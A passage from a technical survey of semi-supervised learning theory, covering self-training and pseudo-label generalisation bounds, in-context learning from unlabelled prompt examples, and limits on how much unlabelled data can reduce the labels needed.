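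Models that allow more dependence between features can also help. On the Shuttle dataset, with 100 labels and 30,000 unlabelled examples, a model in which each feature may depend on one other feature had a much lower error than naive Bayes. Cozman and Cohen also describe a search over many dependence structures that keeps or rejects each one according to its accuracy on the labelled data. The search worked very well with a moderate number of labels but poorly with very few, for much the same reason as cross-validation on Reuters.

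A joint model gains from unlabelled data only through restrictions that link its inputs to its labels. Those restrictions may be false, but removing them all also removes the gain. In the pregnancy example, a model that allows every possible joint distribution of sex, craving and weight gain has seven free parameters. Three describe the frequencies of the feature combinations, and the other four give the probability of a girl for each combination. This model cannot be wrong, but no restriction links the two groups of parameters, so data from unlabelled mothers no longer help to predict the baby's sex.

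Fitting $P(Y\mid X)$ directly removes the input term from the limit and leaves only the label divergence. On the pregnancy data, logistic regression would give weight gain a coefficient of zero, and its label divergence would also be zero, compared with 0.031 nats for naive Bayes even with unlimited labels. However, maximum likelihood then does not use any of the $m$ unlabelled inputs. If the joint model was right, this discards valid information, including the information about $P(X)$ in the labelled examples.

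*Semi-Supervised Classification with Hybrid Generative/Discriminative Methods* (Druck, Pal and colleagues, 2007) studies a compromise between the likelihood of the labels given their inputs and the joint likelihood of all the data. Putting more weight on the label likelihood penalises a poor fit to the labels more heavily while still using the unlabelled inputs. The weight is an extra setting that the user must tune with labelled data.

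## Training on pseudo-labels over several rounds

Self-training needs no model of the inputs, only a classifier and a way to retrain it:

1. Train a classifier with parameters $\theta_0$ on the $n$ labelled examples.
2. Use the current classifier to give pseudo-labels to some or all of the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a new classifier on the pseudo-labelled examples, usually together with the labelled ones.
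4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The one-round mismatch penalty assumes a fixed labelling model. In self-training, the implied distribution at round $t$ combines $P(X)$ with the labels that $\theta_{t-1}$ assigns, so it changes every round. It also depends on the original $n$ labels, because $\theta_0$ was trained on them. If the labelled sample contains too many spam emails about watches, the first filter may mark every email about watches as spam. The second filter is then trained on thousands of emails whose pseudo-labels appear to confirm that rule.

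Some papers overlook this dependence. *CEC-Zero* (2025), which trains a model to correct miswritten characters, applies Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis to parameters trained on 44 million pseudo-labelled pairs. It argues that the parameters are fixed once training ends, so the gap is at most 0.0003. But Hoeffding's inequality requires them to be fixed before anyone looks at the data, as the birthday example showed. The bound also concerns a reward the system generates itself, so even a valid version would not limit the number of wrong corrections.

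### A bound for each round

He, Yan and Tan (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Characterization of the Generalization Error for Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning*, avoid part of the problem by splitting the $m$ unlabelled inputs into batches of $b$ and using a new batch in each round. Given the earlier parameters, the new pseudo-labelled examples are then independent draws from the current implied distribution. If training puts weight $\beta$ on the labelled loss and $1-\beta$ on the pseudo-labelled loss, the expected gap at round $t$ is at most

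$$\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I_i}+\frac{1-\beta}{b}\sum_{j}\mathbb{E}\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,(I'_j+D_t)}.$$

$I_i$ and $I'_j$ are the mutual information between $\theta_t$ and a single labelled or pseudo-labelled example, respectively, given the earlier parameters. $D_t$ is the KL divergence of the implied distribution from the true one, the same mismatch penalty as before but now indexed by round.

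The labelled term needs a correction because the proof assumes that a labelled example still follows $P(X,Y)$ given the earlier parameters. It does not, because the first fit used that example. With $\beta=1$, every round returns the first classifier, so $\theta_1$ adds no information about the labels to what $\theta_0$ contained. The stated bound is then zero, although the gap usually is not. The bound holds if the divergence between the labelled example's distribution given the earlier parameters and $P(X,Y)$ is added under the first root. The problem does not arise when $\beta=0$, the case that the paper works out in detail.

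The bound holds however accurate the pseudo-labels are, because $D_t$ accounts for their errors, but a user cannot easily estimate $D_t$. For hard pseudo-labels, $D_t$ is the average of $-\ln P(\hat y\mid x)$, where $\hat y$ is the pseudo-label. A user can estimate the pseudo-label error rate $q$ from held-out labels, but this gives only a lower limit, $D_t\ge-\ln(1-q)$, and a guarantee needs an upper limit. For a bounded loss, the total variation penalty is the safer choice because it equals $q$.

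### Two overlapping classes

He, Yan and Tan calculate the gap exactly for two equally common classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$. An input $x$ with label $y$ is normally distributed around $y\mu$, where $\mu$ has length 1, with standard deviation $s$ in each of $d$ directions. The learner estimates $\mu$ by $\theta$ and classifies $x$ by the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of $(x,y)$, which is $|x-y\theta|^2/(2s^2)$ plus a constant.

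The first estimate is the average of $y_ix_i$ over the labelled examples, and its gap is $d/n$. In each later round the learner averages $\hat y x$ over a new batch. Let $\rho$ be the cosine of the angle between the previous estimate and $\mu$, and let $\bar\theta_{t-1}$ be the previous estimate scaled to length 1. Rearranging their formulas shows that for large batches

$$\theta_t\approx\big(1-2Q(\rho/s)\big)\,\mu+2s\,\varphi(\rho/s)\,\bar\theta_{t-1},$$

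where $Q$ is the upper tail probability of the standard normal distribution and $\varphi$ is its density. $Q(\rho/s)$ is the pseudo-label error rate. The first term pulls the estimate towards the true mean, and does so more strongly when the pseudo-labels are accurate. The second pulls it back towards the previous estimate, and grows as the classes overlap more. The gap is the average of $(|\theta_t|^2-\theta_t\cdot\mu)/s^2$.

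The paper's examples use $n=10$ and $d=2$. The table gives values calculated from the formulas for very large batches.

| | Little overlap ($s=0.6$) | Much overlap ($s=3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap of the first fit | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gap after many rounds | 0.07 | 0.51 |
| Error rate of the first fit | 5.1% | 42.4% |
| Error rate after many rounds | 4.8% | 40.8% |
| Lowest possible error rate | 4.8% | 36.9% |

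When the classes overlap little, the gap drops in the first round and then stays almost constant, as it did in the paper's simulations. When they overlap a lot, the gap more than doubles, nearly all of it in the first round. He and colleagues conclude that unlabelled data may not improve generalisation in such cases. But the error rate falls in both columns, so a larger gap does not mean a worse classifier here.

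The gap grows because hard pseudo-labels split the overlapping classes at the boundary. The learner averages all inputs on each side of the boundary, including those that belong to the other class, and so places the two means too far apart. With $s=3$ and a perfect direction, the estimated mean has length 2.5 instead of 1. The extra length raises the log-loss but not the classification error, because the classifier uses only the direction of $\theta$.

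Self-training improves the estimated direction whenever the first estimate is better than chance. With $s=3$, about 15% of the first estimates point away from $\mu$ and further rounds make them worse, so the average error rate stops falling at 40.8%.

The overestimated length also explains why learning from labels alone eventually has the smaller gap. With $s=0.6$, the gap after pseudo-labelling cannot fall much below 0.07 however many labels the first fit had, while the labelled-only gap, $d/n=2/n$, keeps falling. The two are equal at about 30 labels, the same crossover the paper finds numerically with 1,000 unlabelled inputs per round.

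Regularising with a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2$ on the training loss divides both the estimate and the gap by $1+s^2\lambda$. This leaves the estimate's direction unchanged, so it changes no predictions or pseudo-labels in this model, but it can lower the expected log-loss. For $s=3$ and a perfect direction, $\lambda\approx0.17$ restores the correct length. A larger $\lambda$ reduces the gap further but increases the risk again.

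He and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained small neural networks on pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, using 500 labelled images, 9,500 unlabelled images and 50 rounds. After roughly five rounds, the gap settled at about 0.25 for horses and ships and about 0.45 for cars and trucks. For cats and dogs, which are harder to tell apart, neither the gap nor the test loss fell, but test accuracy rose. Regularisation limited the growth of the gap and raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, a small difference given that they ran each experiment only three times.

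These experiments reused images across rounds. The researchers drew 2,500 images 50 times from a pool of 9,500, so they used each image about 13 times on average. When they used the whole pool in every round for horses and ships, the gap was larger, possibly because of overfitting.

### Information shared between labels and pseudo-labels

The Gibbs algorithm makes it possible to calculate the effect of the dependence on the original labels exactly. It chooses a hypothesis $w$ at random, with probability proportional to

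$$\pi(w)\,e^{-\gamma\hat R_\beta(w)},$$

where $\pi$ is a distribution fixed in advance, $\hat R_\beta$ is the weighted training loss and $\gamma$ controls the amount of randomness. With $\gamma=0$ the algorithm ignores the data, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches ordinary minimisation of the training loss. It also approximates gradient descent with added noise.

He, Aminian and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Pseudo-Labeling Affect the Generalization Error of the Semi-Supervised Gibbs Algorithm?*, derive its gap for one round of pseudo-labelling. They measure the gap against the labelled training loss alone, whereas the gap in the previous example was measured against the pseudo-labelled loss. Write $\hat U$ for the pseudo-labelled sample, and let $I_S(A;B)$ be the mutual information plus the same divergence in the opposite direction. Then

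$$\mathbb{E}[R(w)-\hat R(w)]=\frac{1}{\gamma\beta}\Big(I_S(w,\hat U;S_n)-I_S(\hat U;S_n)+\Delta_\Lambda\Big).$$

This follows from the logarithm of the algorithm's probability for $w$. We average it over the real samples, then subtract its average when the labelled sample is replaced by a fresh one that was not used to produce $w$ or $\hat U$. The terms for $\pi$ and the pseudo-labelled loss cancel because neither involves the labelled sample. The labelled loss contributes $\gamma\beta$ times the gap, and $\Delta_\Lambda$ is the difference in the logarithm of the normalising constant.

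If $\hat U$ is independent of the labelled sample, $\Delta_\Lambda$ is zero, and the gap depends only on how much information $w$ contains about the labelled sample given $\hat U$. Otherwise, for a loss between 0 and 1, $\Delta_\Lambda$ can change the gap by up to $\sqrt{I(\hat U;S_n)/2}/\beta$. Intuitively, pseudo-labels repeat chance patterns in the labelled sample, so the new classifier fits those patterns more closely. This lowers its labelled training loss without lowering its risk.

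In their first example, the learner estimates $\mu$ in the two-class problem above under a squared loss, weighting all examples equally. The gap is

$$\frac{n}{n+m}\cdot\frac{2s^2d}{n}+\frac{m}{n+m}\cdot2C,$$

where $C$ is the total covariance between $y_ix_i$ for a labelled example and $\hat y_jx_j$ for a pseudo-labelled one. This is a weighted average of the labelled-only gap, $2s^2d/n$, and $2C$. As $m/n$ grows, the gap moves from the first value to the second. It would tend to zero if all the added examples had true labels.

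The gap fell as $m/n$ grew in all of the paper's plots, but it need not fall in general. With $n=10$ and $d=2$, the formula gives a limit of about 0.01 for $s=0.6$, well below the labelled-only gap of 0.144. For $s=3$, the limit is about 4.5, above the labelled-only gap of 3.6.

He, Aminian and colleagues suggest choosing the pseudo-labelling method that shares the least information with the labelled sample. Following this advice alone is risky, because labels assigned by coin toss give a small generalisation gap but carry no information about the true labels and are useless. In an example with $n=5$ and $s=1$, they recommend a confidence threshold of about 7 or more. In two dimensions hardly any input would pass it, so the learner would discard almost all the pseudo-labels. The formula requires no assumption about the pseudo-labels' accuracy, and a user cannot compute the shared information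 from one labelled sample.

Their second example, logistic regression, shows that the gap can shrink while the excess risk grows. With 1,000 labels and two normally distributed classes, the gap kept falling as $m/n$ rose to 100, but the excess risk within the hypothesis class first fell and then rose. More pseudo-labels reduced the variance of the estimate but also moved it towards the hypothesis that best fits the wrong labels.

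### When neighbours correct the mistakes

To guarantee that the new classifier is better than the one that supplied its labels, we must assume that the correct pseudo-labels can outweigh the wrong ones. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) assumes that every input has a single true label and that classes are well connected. Let $B(x)$ be the set of all slightly altered versions of an input $x$, such as crops or rotations of a photograph. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap. A class satisfies $(a,c)$-expansion if every subset $V$ whose probability within the class, $P(V)$, is at most $a$ has neighbours with total probability at least $\min\{c\,P(V), 1\}$.

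They also assume that alterations rarely turn an input into a member of another class (separation). Training then rewards agreement with the pseudo-labels and consistency, which means giving the same label to all of $B(x)$.

A simplified case shows how expansion leads to an error bound. Suppose alterations never change the true label and the new classifier is perfectly consistent. Let $e$ be the pseudo-label error rate, $v$ the probability that the pseudo-label and the new classifier are both wrong, and $u$ the probability that only the new classifier is wrong.

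The new classifier and the pseudo-label are both wrong on a set of inputs with probability $v$. By consistency, the classifier makes the same mistake on every neighbour of these inputs. By expansion, the set and its neighbours together have probability at least $cv$, so the neighbours outside the set have probability at least $(c-1)v$. Their pseudo-labels are correct, since the set contains every input where both are wrong. The probability $u$ that only the classifier is wrong is therefore at least $(c-1)v$.

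The true classifier is also consistent, and it disagrees with the pseudo-labels at rate $e$. The new classifier disagrees with them at least whenever either it or the pseudo-label is wrong but not both, which has probability $u+(e-v)$. Since training chose the consistent classifier with the least disagreement, $u+e-v\le e$, and so $u\le v$. If $c>2$, both inequalities can hold only when $u=v=0$, which means the new classifier makes no mistakes.

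The same steps work when separation is imperfect. Suppose alterations change the true label for a fraction $\nu$ of inputs, and training minimises the disagreement rate plus twice the inconsistency rate. The error rate is then at most $2c\nu/(c-2)$ if the pseudo-labels are wrong on at most a fraction $1/c$ of each class. With $c=4$ and $\nu=0.01$, the bound is 4%, even if a quarter of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) extends the theorem of Wei and colleagues to the case where some errors count more than others, and assumes an expansion factor above 3.

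Expansion can fail when a class has separate parts. For example, some people write the digit 7 with a bar through it. If the first classifier mislabels every barred 7, and no small alteration turns a barred 7 into a plain one, then the barred 7s have no correctly labelled neighbours and consistency training preserves the mistake.

A user can estimate the pseudo-label error rate in each class from held-out labels. Expansion is much harder to check because it concerns every small subset of the whole population. It doesn't hold in a training sample, where the examples are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, an image generator, as a stand-in for the population. By searching among all the images it could produce, they found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away. This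 makes expansion plausible for generated images but gives no value of $c$ for a user's own data.

### Starting from a weak classifier

For a mixture of two classes, assumptions about the shape of the distributions can replace expansion. In *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models*, Frei, Zou and colleagues (2021) study two equally common classes centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, each with a single peak and the same spread in every direction. In each round, their algorithm labels a new batch with the current linear classifier, takes one gradient step and rescales the weights to length 1.

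If the first classifier's error rate is below a constant $C_{\text{err}}$, the final error rate is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible one. This takes roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ unlabelled inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the classes are far enough apart, a number of labels proportional to $d$ is enough to train the first classifier, and that number does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

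The theorem requires a much more accurate first classifier than the word "weak" in the title suggests. It limits that classifier's error rate to $C_{\text{err}}=r^2/(72\,C_\ell K)$, where $C_\ell$ is at least 1 and any two-dimensional projection of the noise has density at least $1/K$ within a distance $r$ of its centre. Total probability cannot exceed 1, so $r^2/K$ is at most $1/\pi$, and the limit is at most 0.44% for any distribution that the theorem covers. For normal noise and the logistic loss, the limit is about 0.08%, which no classifier can reach unless the class means are more than six standard deviations apart.

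The condition is probably this strict because of the proof, since any start better than chance was enough in the large-batch calculation above. Still, the theorem as stated does not cover a starting classifier with 80% accuracy. Checking the condition also takes many labels. Confirming an error rate below 0.08% with 95% confidence requires about 3,700 held-out labels, and the classifier must make no mistakes on them.

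### Counting the errors of every round

Other bounds include the pseudo-label error rate explicitly. For a single round, *From Ambiguity to Action* bounds the excess risk within the class by the sum of a sampling term and a pseudo-label error term, the latter of which can be estimated from held-out labels.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It on a Leash*, extend the idea to many rounds by adding up the error rates. If the loss is at most $U$ and the error rate at round $t$ is $\epsilon_t$, their bound contains $U\sum_t\epsilon_t$ and a sampling term for every round. With $U=1$ and a constant error rate of 5%, the first sum alone reaches 1 after 20 rounds. They say that the rates may stay constant while their sum remains bounded, but over unlimited rounds this is possible only if the constant is zero. The bound also assumes that each round lowers the risk by some amount $\lambda_t$,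 which is part of what one would want to prove.

Their method accepts a pseudo-label only when the classifier is confident about both a mildly and a strongly altered version of an image and gives both the same label. On versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, it averaged 76.4% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the best competing method.

*Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (Pan and Woodard, 2025) analyses co-training, in which two classifiers see different parts of the input, such as the text and the picture, and label examples for each other. The analysis assumes that the two parts are independent given the true label and that confident pseudo-labels are correct with high probability. One can test the second assumption on held-out labels.

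Their proof limits each classifier's new error rate to at most a weighted average of the two old rates plus a constant. They conclude from this that the larger error rate shrinks geometrically. That does not follow when both classifiers start at 20%, because the weighted average is also 20%.

The bound in *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning* (Loh, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022) includes a term that compares the model's probability for each pseudo-label with its probability for the true label. Computing this term requires the true labels of the unlabelled inputs. The term also seems to have the wrong sign. Replacing a pseudo-label's log-loss with the true label's means adding $\ln\big(p(\hat y\mid x)/p(y\mid x)\big)$, but the published bound subtracts it, so confident mistakes would lower the bound.

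A different approach is to require stability. *Generalization Bounds and Stopping Rules for Learning with Adaptively Selected Data* (2025) covers learners that choose or label their own training data. Its main bounds require the process to converge, and one of them requires any change in the current fit and sample to cause a smaller change in the next sample. One can examine this condition without true labels because it concerns the algorithm. Hard pseudo-labels can violate this condition, because a tiny change in the parameters can flip a label. Even a stable process may settle on wrong labels.

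The number of rounds can affect the error. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) studies linear regression with more parameters than examples, and splits the error into two parts. Each round removes some of the noise that the first fit absorbed, but also loses some of the signal. The total error first falls and then rises, which is an argument for stopping early. Finding the stopping point requires held-out labels.

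### Unlabelled examples in a prompt

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, ask whether a transformer can also use unlabelled examples in the prompt. Each prompt contains $n$ labelled and $m$ unlabelled points from the two-class normal mixture above, with a zero in place of each missing label. They draw a new random $\mu$ for every prompt.

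The best network with one layer of linear attention (a simplified form of the transformer's main operation) provably ignores the unlabelled points. It estimates $\mu$ by $X^\top y$, the sum of the inputs multiplied by their labels. Unlabelled inputs have a zero in place of a label, so they add nothing to the sum. In an experiment with 10 labelled points, adding unlabelled points to bring the total to about 10,000 did not improve the network's accuracy.

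Further layers can multiply this estimate by $X^\top X$, which amounts to a round of self-training with soft labels. Multiplying the estimate by $X$ scores every point, and multiplying the scores by $X^\top$ produces a new estimate. A network with $L$ layers can reach powers of $X^\top X$ up to $(3^L-3)/2$, which is 3 for two layers and 120 for five.

With unlimited unlabelled points, two layers are enough to find the line through $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The labels then only have to determine which end is which, and the error rate is

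$$Q(1/s)+Q(\sqrt n/s)-2\,Q(1/s)\,Q(\sqrt n/s).$$

For $s=1$, $n=10$ and $d=10$, this gives 15.9%, almost the lowest possible rate, compared with about 24% for the one-layer network. For $s=3$ and $n=10$ it gives 40.8%, the same limit that hard self-training reached above. The result assumes that the inputs form two symmetric clusters that match the classes, but not that the pseudo-labels are accurate. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) proves a related result for several classes. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can carry out a procedure like EM, and its error falls as the prompt includes more unlabelled examples.

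Li and colleagues also applied the idea to TabPFN, a transformer that classifies the rows of a table from labelled rows in its prompt. They fed its soft pseudo-labels back into the prompt up to five times. Average accuracy over 17 datasets rose from 68.8% to 73.2%, with gains on 15 of them. The method chooses among the rounds using a score called validation risk, but this measures only how confident the pseudo-labels are, so it cannot detect confident mistakes.

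The four largest relative gains came from datasets with classes of unequal size. If the test data had the same class proportions as the full datasets, always predicting the more common class would have been more accurate than the improved model on all four. Part of the average gain may therefore come from predicting the common class more often. The gain on one dataset with classes of equal size, from 71.3% to 77.1%, is better evidence that the unlabelled rows helped.

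## Limits on the gain, and how to compare learners fairly

Unlimited unlabelled data would reveal the input distribution exactly. Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, give a learner this distribution and work out how many labels that saves. Any limit on the saving also applies to a learner with a finite number $m$ of unlabelled examples, which has less information about the inputs.

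### Knowing the whole input distribution

Suppose a spam filter gives each email a score and marks it as spam if the score exceeds a threshold. In the realisable case, some threshold makes no mistakes. Every threshold between the highest-scoring legitimate email and the lowest-scoring spam among $n$ labelled emails fits the data.

A labelled-only learner can choose the lower end of this range. Its risk exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if no labelled email fell in the stretch of probability $\varepsilon$ just below the true threshold, which happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. So $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels are enough for a risk of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 300 labels.

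A learner who knows $P(X)$ can instead choose the threshold that splits the probability of the range in half. If the range contains 4% of all email, a threshold at the lower end may misclassify 4%, but one at this midpoint misclassifies at most 2%. A learner with only labelled data can't find the midpoint reliably, because emails may be much more common near one end of the range. With the midpoint, $(\ln(1/\delta)+\ln2)/(2\varepsilon)$ labels are enough, which is 185 in the example.

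The midpoint rule is a special case of a method by Kääriäinen (2005), in *Generalization Error Bounds Using Unlabeled Data*. The method uses unlabelled inputs to estimate how often hypotheses disagree within the version space, the set of all hypotheses that fit every labelled example. It then picks the centre, the hypothesis whose largest disagreement with any other member is smallest. If the centre disagrees with every member on at most 2% of inputs, any two members disagree on at most 4%, so picking the centre instead of an arbitrary member improves the guaranteed error by at most a factor of two. Kääriäinen concedes that the method has little practical use, because it requires a hypothesis that makes no mistakes.

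For thresholds, no other method can do much better. A learner who knows $P(X)$ can replace each score by the share of emails that score lower, which spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1. All smooth input distributions are therefore equally hard for such a learner. Suppose the true threshold is drawn at random from the same interval. The $n$ labelled scores cut the interval into $n+1$ gaps, and the labels show only which gap contains the threshold. Any rule the learner chooses is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth only for thresholds in a stretch of length $2\varepsilon$, so in a gap of length $g$ it fails on a stretch of at least $g-2\varepsilon$. Averaged over samples, the total length on which the learner fails is at least $(1-2\varepsilon)^{n+1}$. In the example, this exceeds 5% unless the learner has at least 148 labels.

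Knowing the input distribution thus saves at most about half the labels. It may save less, because Ben-David and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that labelled-only learning needs the full $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$.

The agnostic case uses rules that mark up to $d$ separate intervals of scores as spam. Suppose the line of scores is divided into $2d$ cells of equal probability, and the spam probability in each cell is slightly above or slightly below 1/2. A learner that knows $P(X)$ knows where the cells are, but it needs labels to find out whether each cell's spam probability is above or below 1/2. Detecting a difference of order $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ labels per cell. The total is of order $(2d+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$, which labelled-only learning also achieves up to a constant factor.

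They conjecture that the same holds for every hypothesis class, with a constant that does not depend on the input distribution, $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. The comparison uses the worst labelling for each learner separately.

Learners have to be compared on their worst labellings because, for every learner, there is some problem on which a lucky guess does better. A labelled-only learner could start with a threshold chosen in advance, keep it if it fits all the labels, and otherwise learn as usual. If that threshold happens to be right, the learner needs no labels. Ben-David and colleagues use this trick to prove that no semi-supervised learner of thresholds is at least as good as every sound labelled-only learner on every distribution.

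### Inputs that carry no information about the labels

Another pessimistic argument starts from how the data are generated. Hansen's Bayesian learner could discard unlabelled data when the inputs and the labels had separate parameters that were independent under the prior. In Bayes' rule, the unlabelled inputs then affect only a factor that involves the input parameters, and this factor cancels. Mey and Loog describe an earlier result by Seeger (2000) that reaches the same conclusion for data generated this way.

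Schölkopf and colleagues (2012) offer a way to judge when the condition is plausible. They assume that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect. Under this assumption, $P(X)$ carries no information about $P(Y\mid X)$ if the inputs cause the label, but it may if the label causes the inputs. For example, the number of people who smoke gives no information about how smoking causes disease, but symptoms may cluster by disease because the disease produces them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2019) therefore designed a method that uses unlabelled data only for features that are effects of the label. The argument depends on the assumption about causes, and applying it requires knowing which way causation runs.

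Even when $P(X)$ contains no information about $P(Y\mid X)$, it still affects the risk, as with the filter that failed on short emails. It can also determine which filter is better. Suppose short emails are spam with probability 0.8 and long ones with probability 0.3, and the class contains only two filters, one that marks everything as spam and one that marks nothing. The first is better if more than 40% of emails are short. A learner can estimate that share from unlabelled emails, even if the share is unrelated to the two spam rates.

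The gain is a constant factor. If half of all emails are short, the overall spam rate is 0.55, and estimating it directly from $n$ labels has variance $0.2475/n$. Estimating the spam rates for short and long emails separately and weighting them by their known shares reduces the variance to about $0.185/n$. The direct estimate would need about a third more labels to match this. Sokolovska and colleagues (2008) analyse this kind of reweighting for models of the label distribution. According to Mey and Loog, the method's large-sample gain appears only when the model is misspecified. That is the case here because neither filter uses length.

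### How large the gap can be

Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, confirm most of the conjecture for the realisable case and show where it fails. For a class of $k$ hypotheses that includes "always 0" and "always 1", they construct a labelled-only learner that needs at most a constant times $\ln k$ as many labels as the best learner that knows $P(X)$. The labelled-only learner is allowed a risk of $2\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$, and they note that such a result is impossible without this allowance, even for simple classes.

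In the main case of the proof, let $r$ be the smallest disagreement between two hypotheses that is at least $2\varepsilon$, and suppose $r\le1/4$. If the true hypothesis is one of two that disagree on a region of probability $r$, all $n$ labelled examples miss this region with probability $(1-r)^n$. The learner then has to guess between them, and no prediction rule can be within $\varepsilon$ of both. Even a learner who knows $P(X)$ therefore needs about $\ln(1/(2\delta))/(2r)$ labels.

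A labelled-only learner can pick any hypothesis that fits $\ln(k/\delta)/r$ labelled examples. With probability $1-\delta$, the disagreement between that hypothesis and the truth is below $r$. No two hypotheses have a disagreement between $2\varepsilon$ and $r$, so the risk is then below $2\varepsilon$. With $k=1{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, this learner needs at most $9.90/r$ labels and a learner that knows the inputs needs at least $1.15/r$, so knowing the inputs reduces the number of labels by at most a factor of 8.6.

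For infinite classes with VC dimension $d$, the factor is at most of order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, which is not quite the conjectured constant because of the logarithm. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) prove that the factor is sometimes of order $d$, so even a gain that is constant in $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily large for a suitable class. Mey and Loog listed the agnostic counterpart as an open problem in 2020.

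When the VC dimension is infinite, the gap has no limit. The construction of Darnstädt and colleagues uses strings of zeros and ones, which can be read as answers to a long yes–no questionnaire. The label is the answer to one unknown question. The question with the $i$-th highest rate of "yes" answers has a rate of $1/\log_2(3+i)$, which is 50% at rank 1, 43% at rank 2 and still about 10% at rank 1,000. The learner does not know which question has which rank.

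Suppose the target risk is 0.1. A learner who knows $P(X)$ can ignore every question with a yes rate of at most 5%, since "always no" predicts its answer well enough. Fewer than $2^{20}$ questions (about a million) remain, however long the questionnaire is. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, so the learner needs few labels to choose among them. In general, the number of labels needed is of order $1/\varepsilon^2+\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$.

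Suppose the label is the answer to the evenly split question. In a long enough questionnaire, many questions that people rarely answer "yes" to will by chance have the same answers as the label on all $n$ labelled questionnaires. Their rate of "yes" answers in the labelled sample will also be the same, so a learner that uses only labelled data cannot tell them apart from the right question. For every $n$, a long enough questionnaire makes this learner's predictions hardly better than coin tosses.

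The questionnaire has to be long. With ten labels, five of each kind, the expected number of accidental matches reaches one at about four million questions. With twenty labels, ten of each kind, it takes about $4\times10^{17}$ questions. The theorem therefore matters for what can be proved in general, but it does not imply that any particular dataset has a large gap.

About $\ln(\text{length}/\delta)/\varepsilon$ unlabelled questionnaires are enough to reveal the true rates. This number is finite for each input distribution, but the family contains questionnaires of every length, so no single number is enough for every length.

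### A fixed set of problems and a finite sample

Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019), in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?*, argue that a fair comparison must rule this out. Let $L(n,m)$ be the minimax excess risk within the class, over a fixed set of allowed distributions. In their definition, unlabelled data help if there is some function $m(n)$ for which

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{L(n,m(n))}{L(n,0)}=0.$$

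To show a faster rate, the best semi-supervised learner must improve on the best labelled-only learner by a factor that grows without limit. Constant factors do not count, even an improvement from $d/n$ to $1/n$ with $d$ fixed. This test is too strict for a user with a labelling budget, but it is a clear one for claims about rates.

They find that earlier proofs of a gain follow one of three patterns, each of which they consider restrictive:

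- The semi-supervised learner knows $P(X)$ exactly, as in the work of Castelli and Cover on known class distributions.
- The set of allowed distributions changes with the sample sizes. Singh and colleagues (2009), for example, study regression with inputs in separate regions of a $d$-dimensional space. Their semi-supervised learner is faster if the distance between regions is above roughly $m^{-1/d}$ and below $n^{-1/d}$. With two dimensions, 100 labels and 10,000 unlabelled inputs, that means distances between 0.01 and 0.1. If the user collects 10,000 labels, the labelled inputs reveal the regions too, and the comparison has to move to smaller distances.
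- The set of distributions is fixed, but contains only those whose relevant feature is easy to estimate from unlabelled inputs, such as regions that are always at least 0.05 apart.

The objection to the first pattern has a proof of a few lines. Their Theorem 1 states that if labelled-only learning cannot bring the worst-case excess risk down to zero, semi-supervised learning with any $m(n)$ cannot either. A learner with $n+m(n)$ labels can always forget $m(n)$ of them and run the semi-supervised method, so

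$$L(n+m(n),0)\le L(n,m(n)).$$

If the right-hand side tends to zero, so does the left. Then $L(n,0)$ also tends to zero, because extra labels never increase the minimax risk. The questionnaires are consistent with this theorem because their $m$ depends on the length as well as on $n$.

The same inequality limits how much a given unlabelled sample can achieve. Suppose the labelled-only rate is $n^{-\alpha}$ for some $\alpha>0$. If unlabelled data help, $L(n+m,0)/L(n,0)$ must tend to zero. This ratio behaves like $(n/(n+m))^\alpha$, so $m/n$ must tend to infinity. For a fixed sample, adding 10,000 unlabelled inputs to 500 labelled examples cannot reduce the minimax excess risk more than adding 10,000 labelled examples would. If that risk is exactly proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the reduction is therefore at most a factor of $\sqrt{21}\approx4.6$.

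Some problems come close to this limit. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) proves that, for models with continuous parameters and under certain conditions, the labelled-only rate is $1/n$ and the semi-supervised rate is $1/n^{1+\gamma}$ when $m$ grows like $n^{1+\gamma}$. In such models, an unlabelled example reduces the error as much as a labelled one, up to a constant factor.

### Labels that no input can reveal

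The definition asks for a set of distributions in which inputs and labels are connected. If part of the labelling is arbitrary, the rate can't improve. Theorem 2 of Göpfert and colleagues covers classes of finite VC dimension. Suppose two hypotheses disagree on a region of probability $c$, and the allowed distributions include some in which the label there is 1 with probability $1/2+\alpha$ and others in which it is 1 with probability $1/2-\alpha$, for every small $\alpha$ and with the same $P(X)$. (The first hypothesis must not predict 0 and 1 equally often in the region, because both hypotheses would then have the same risk.)

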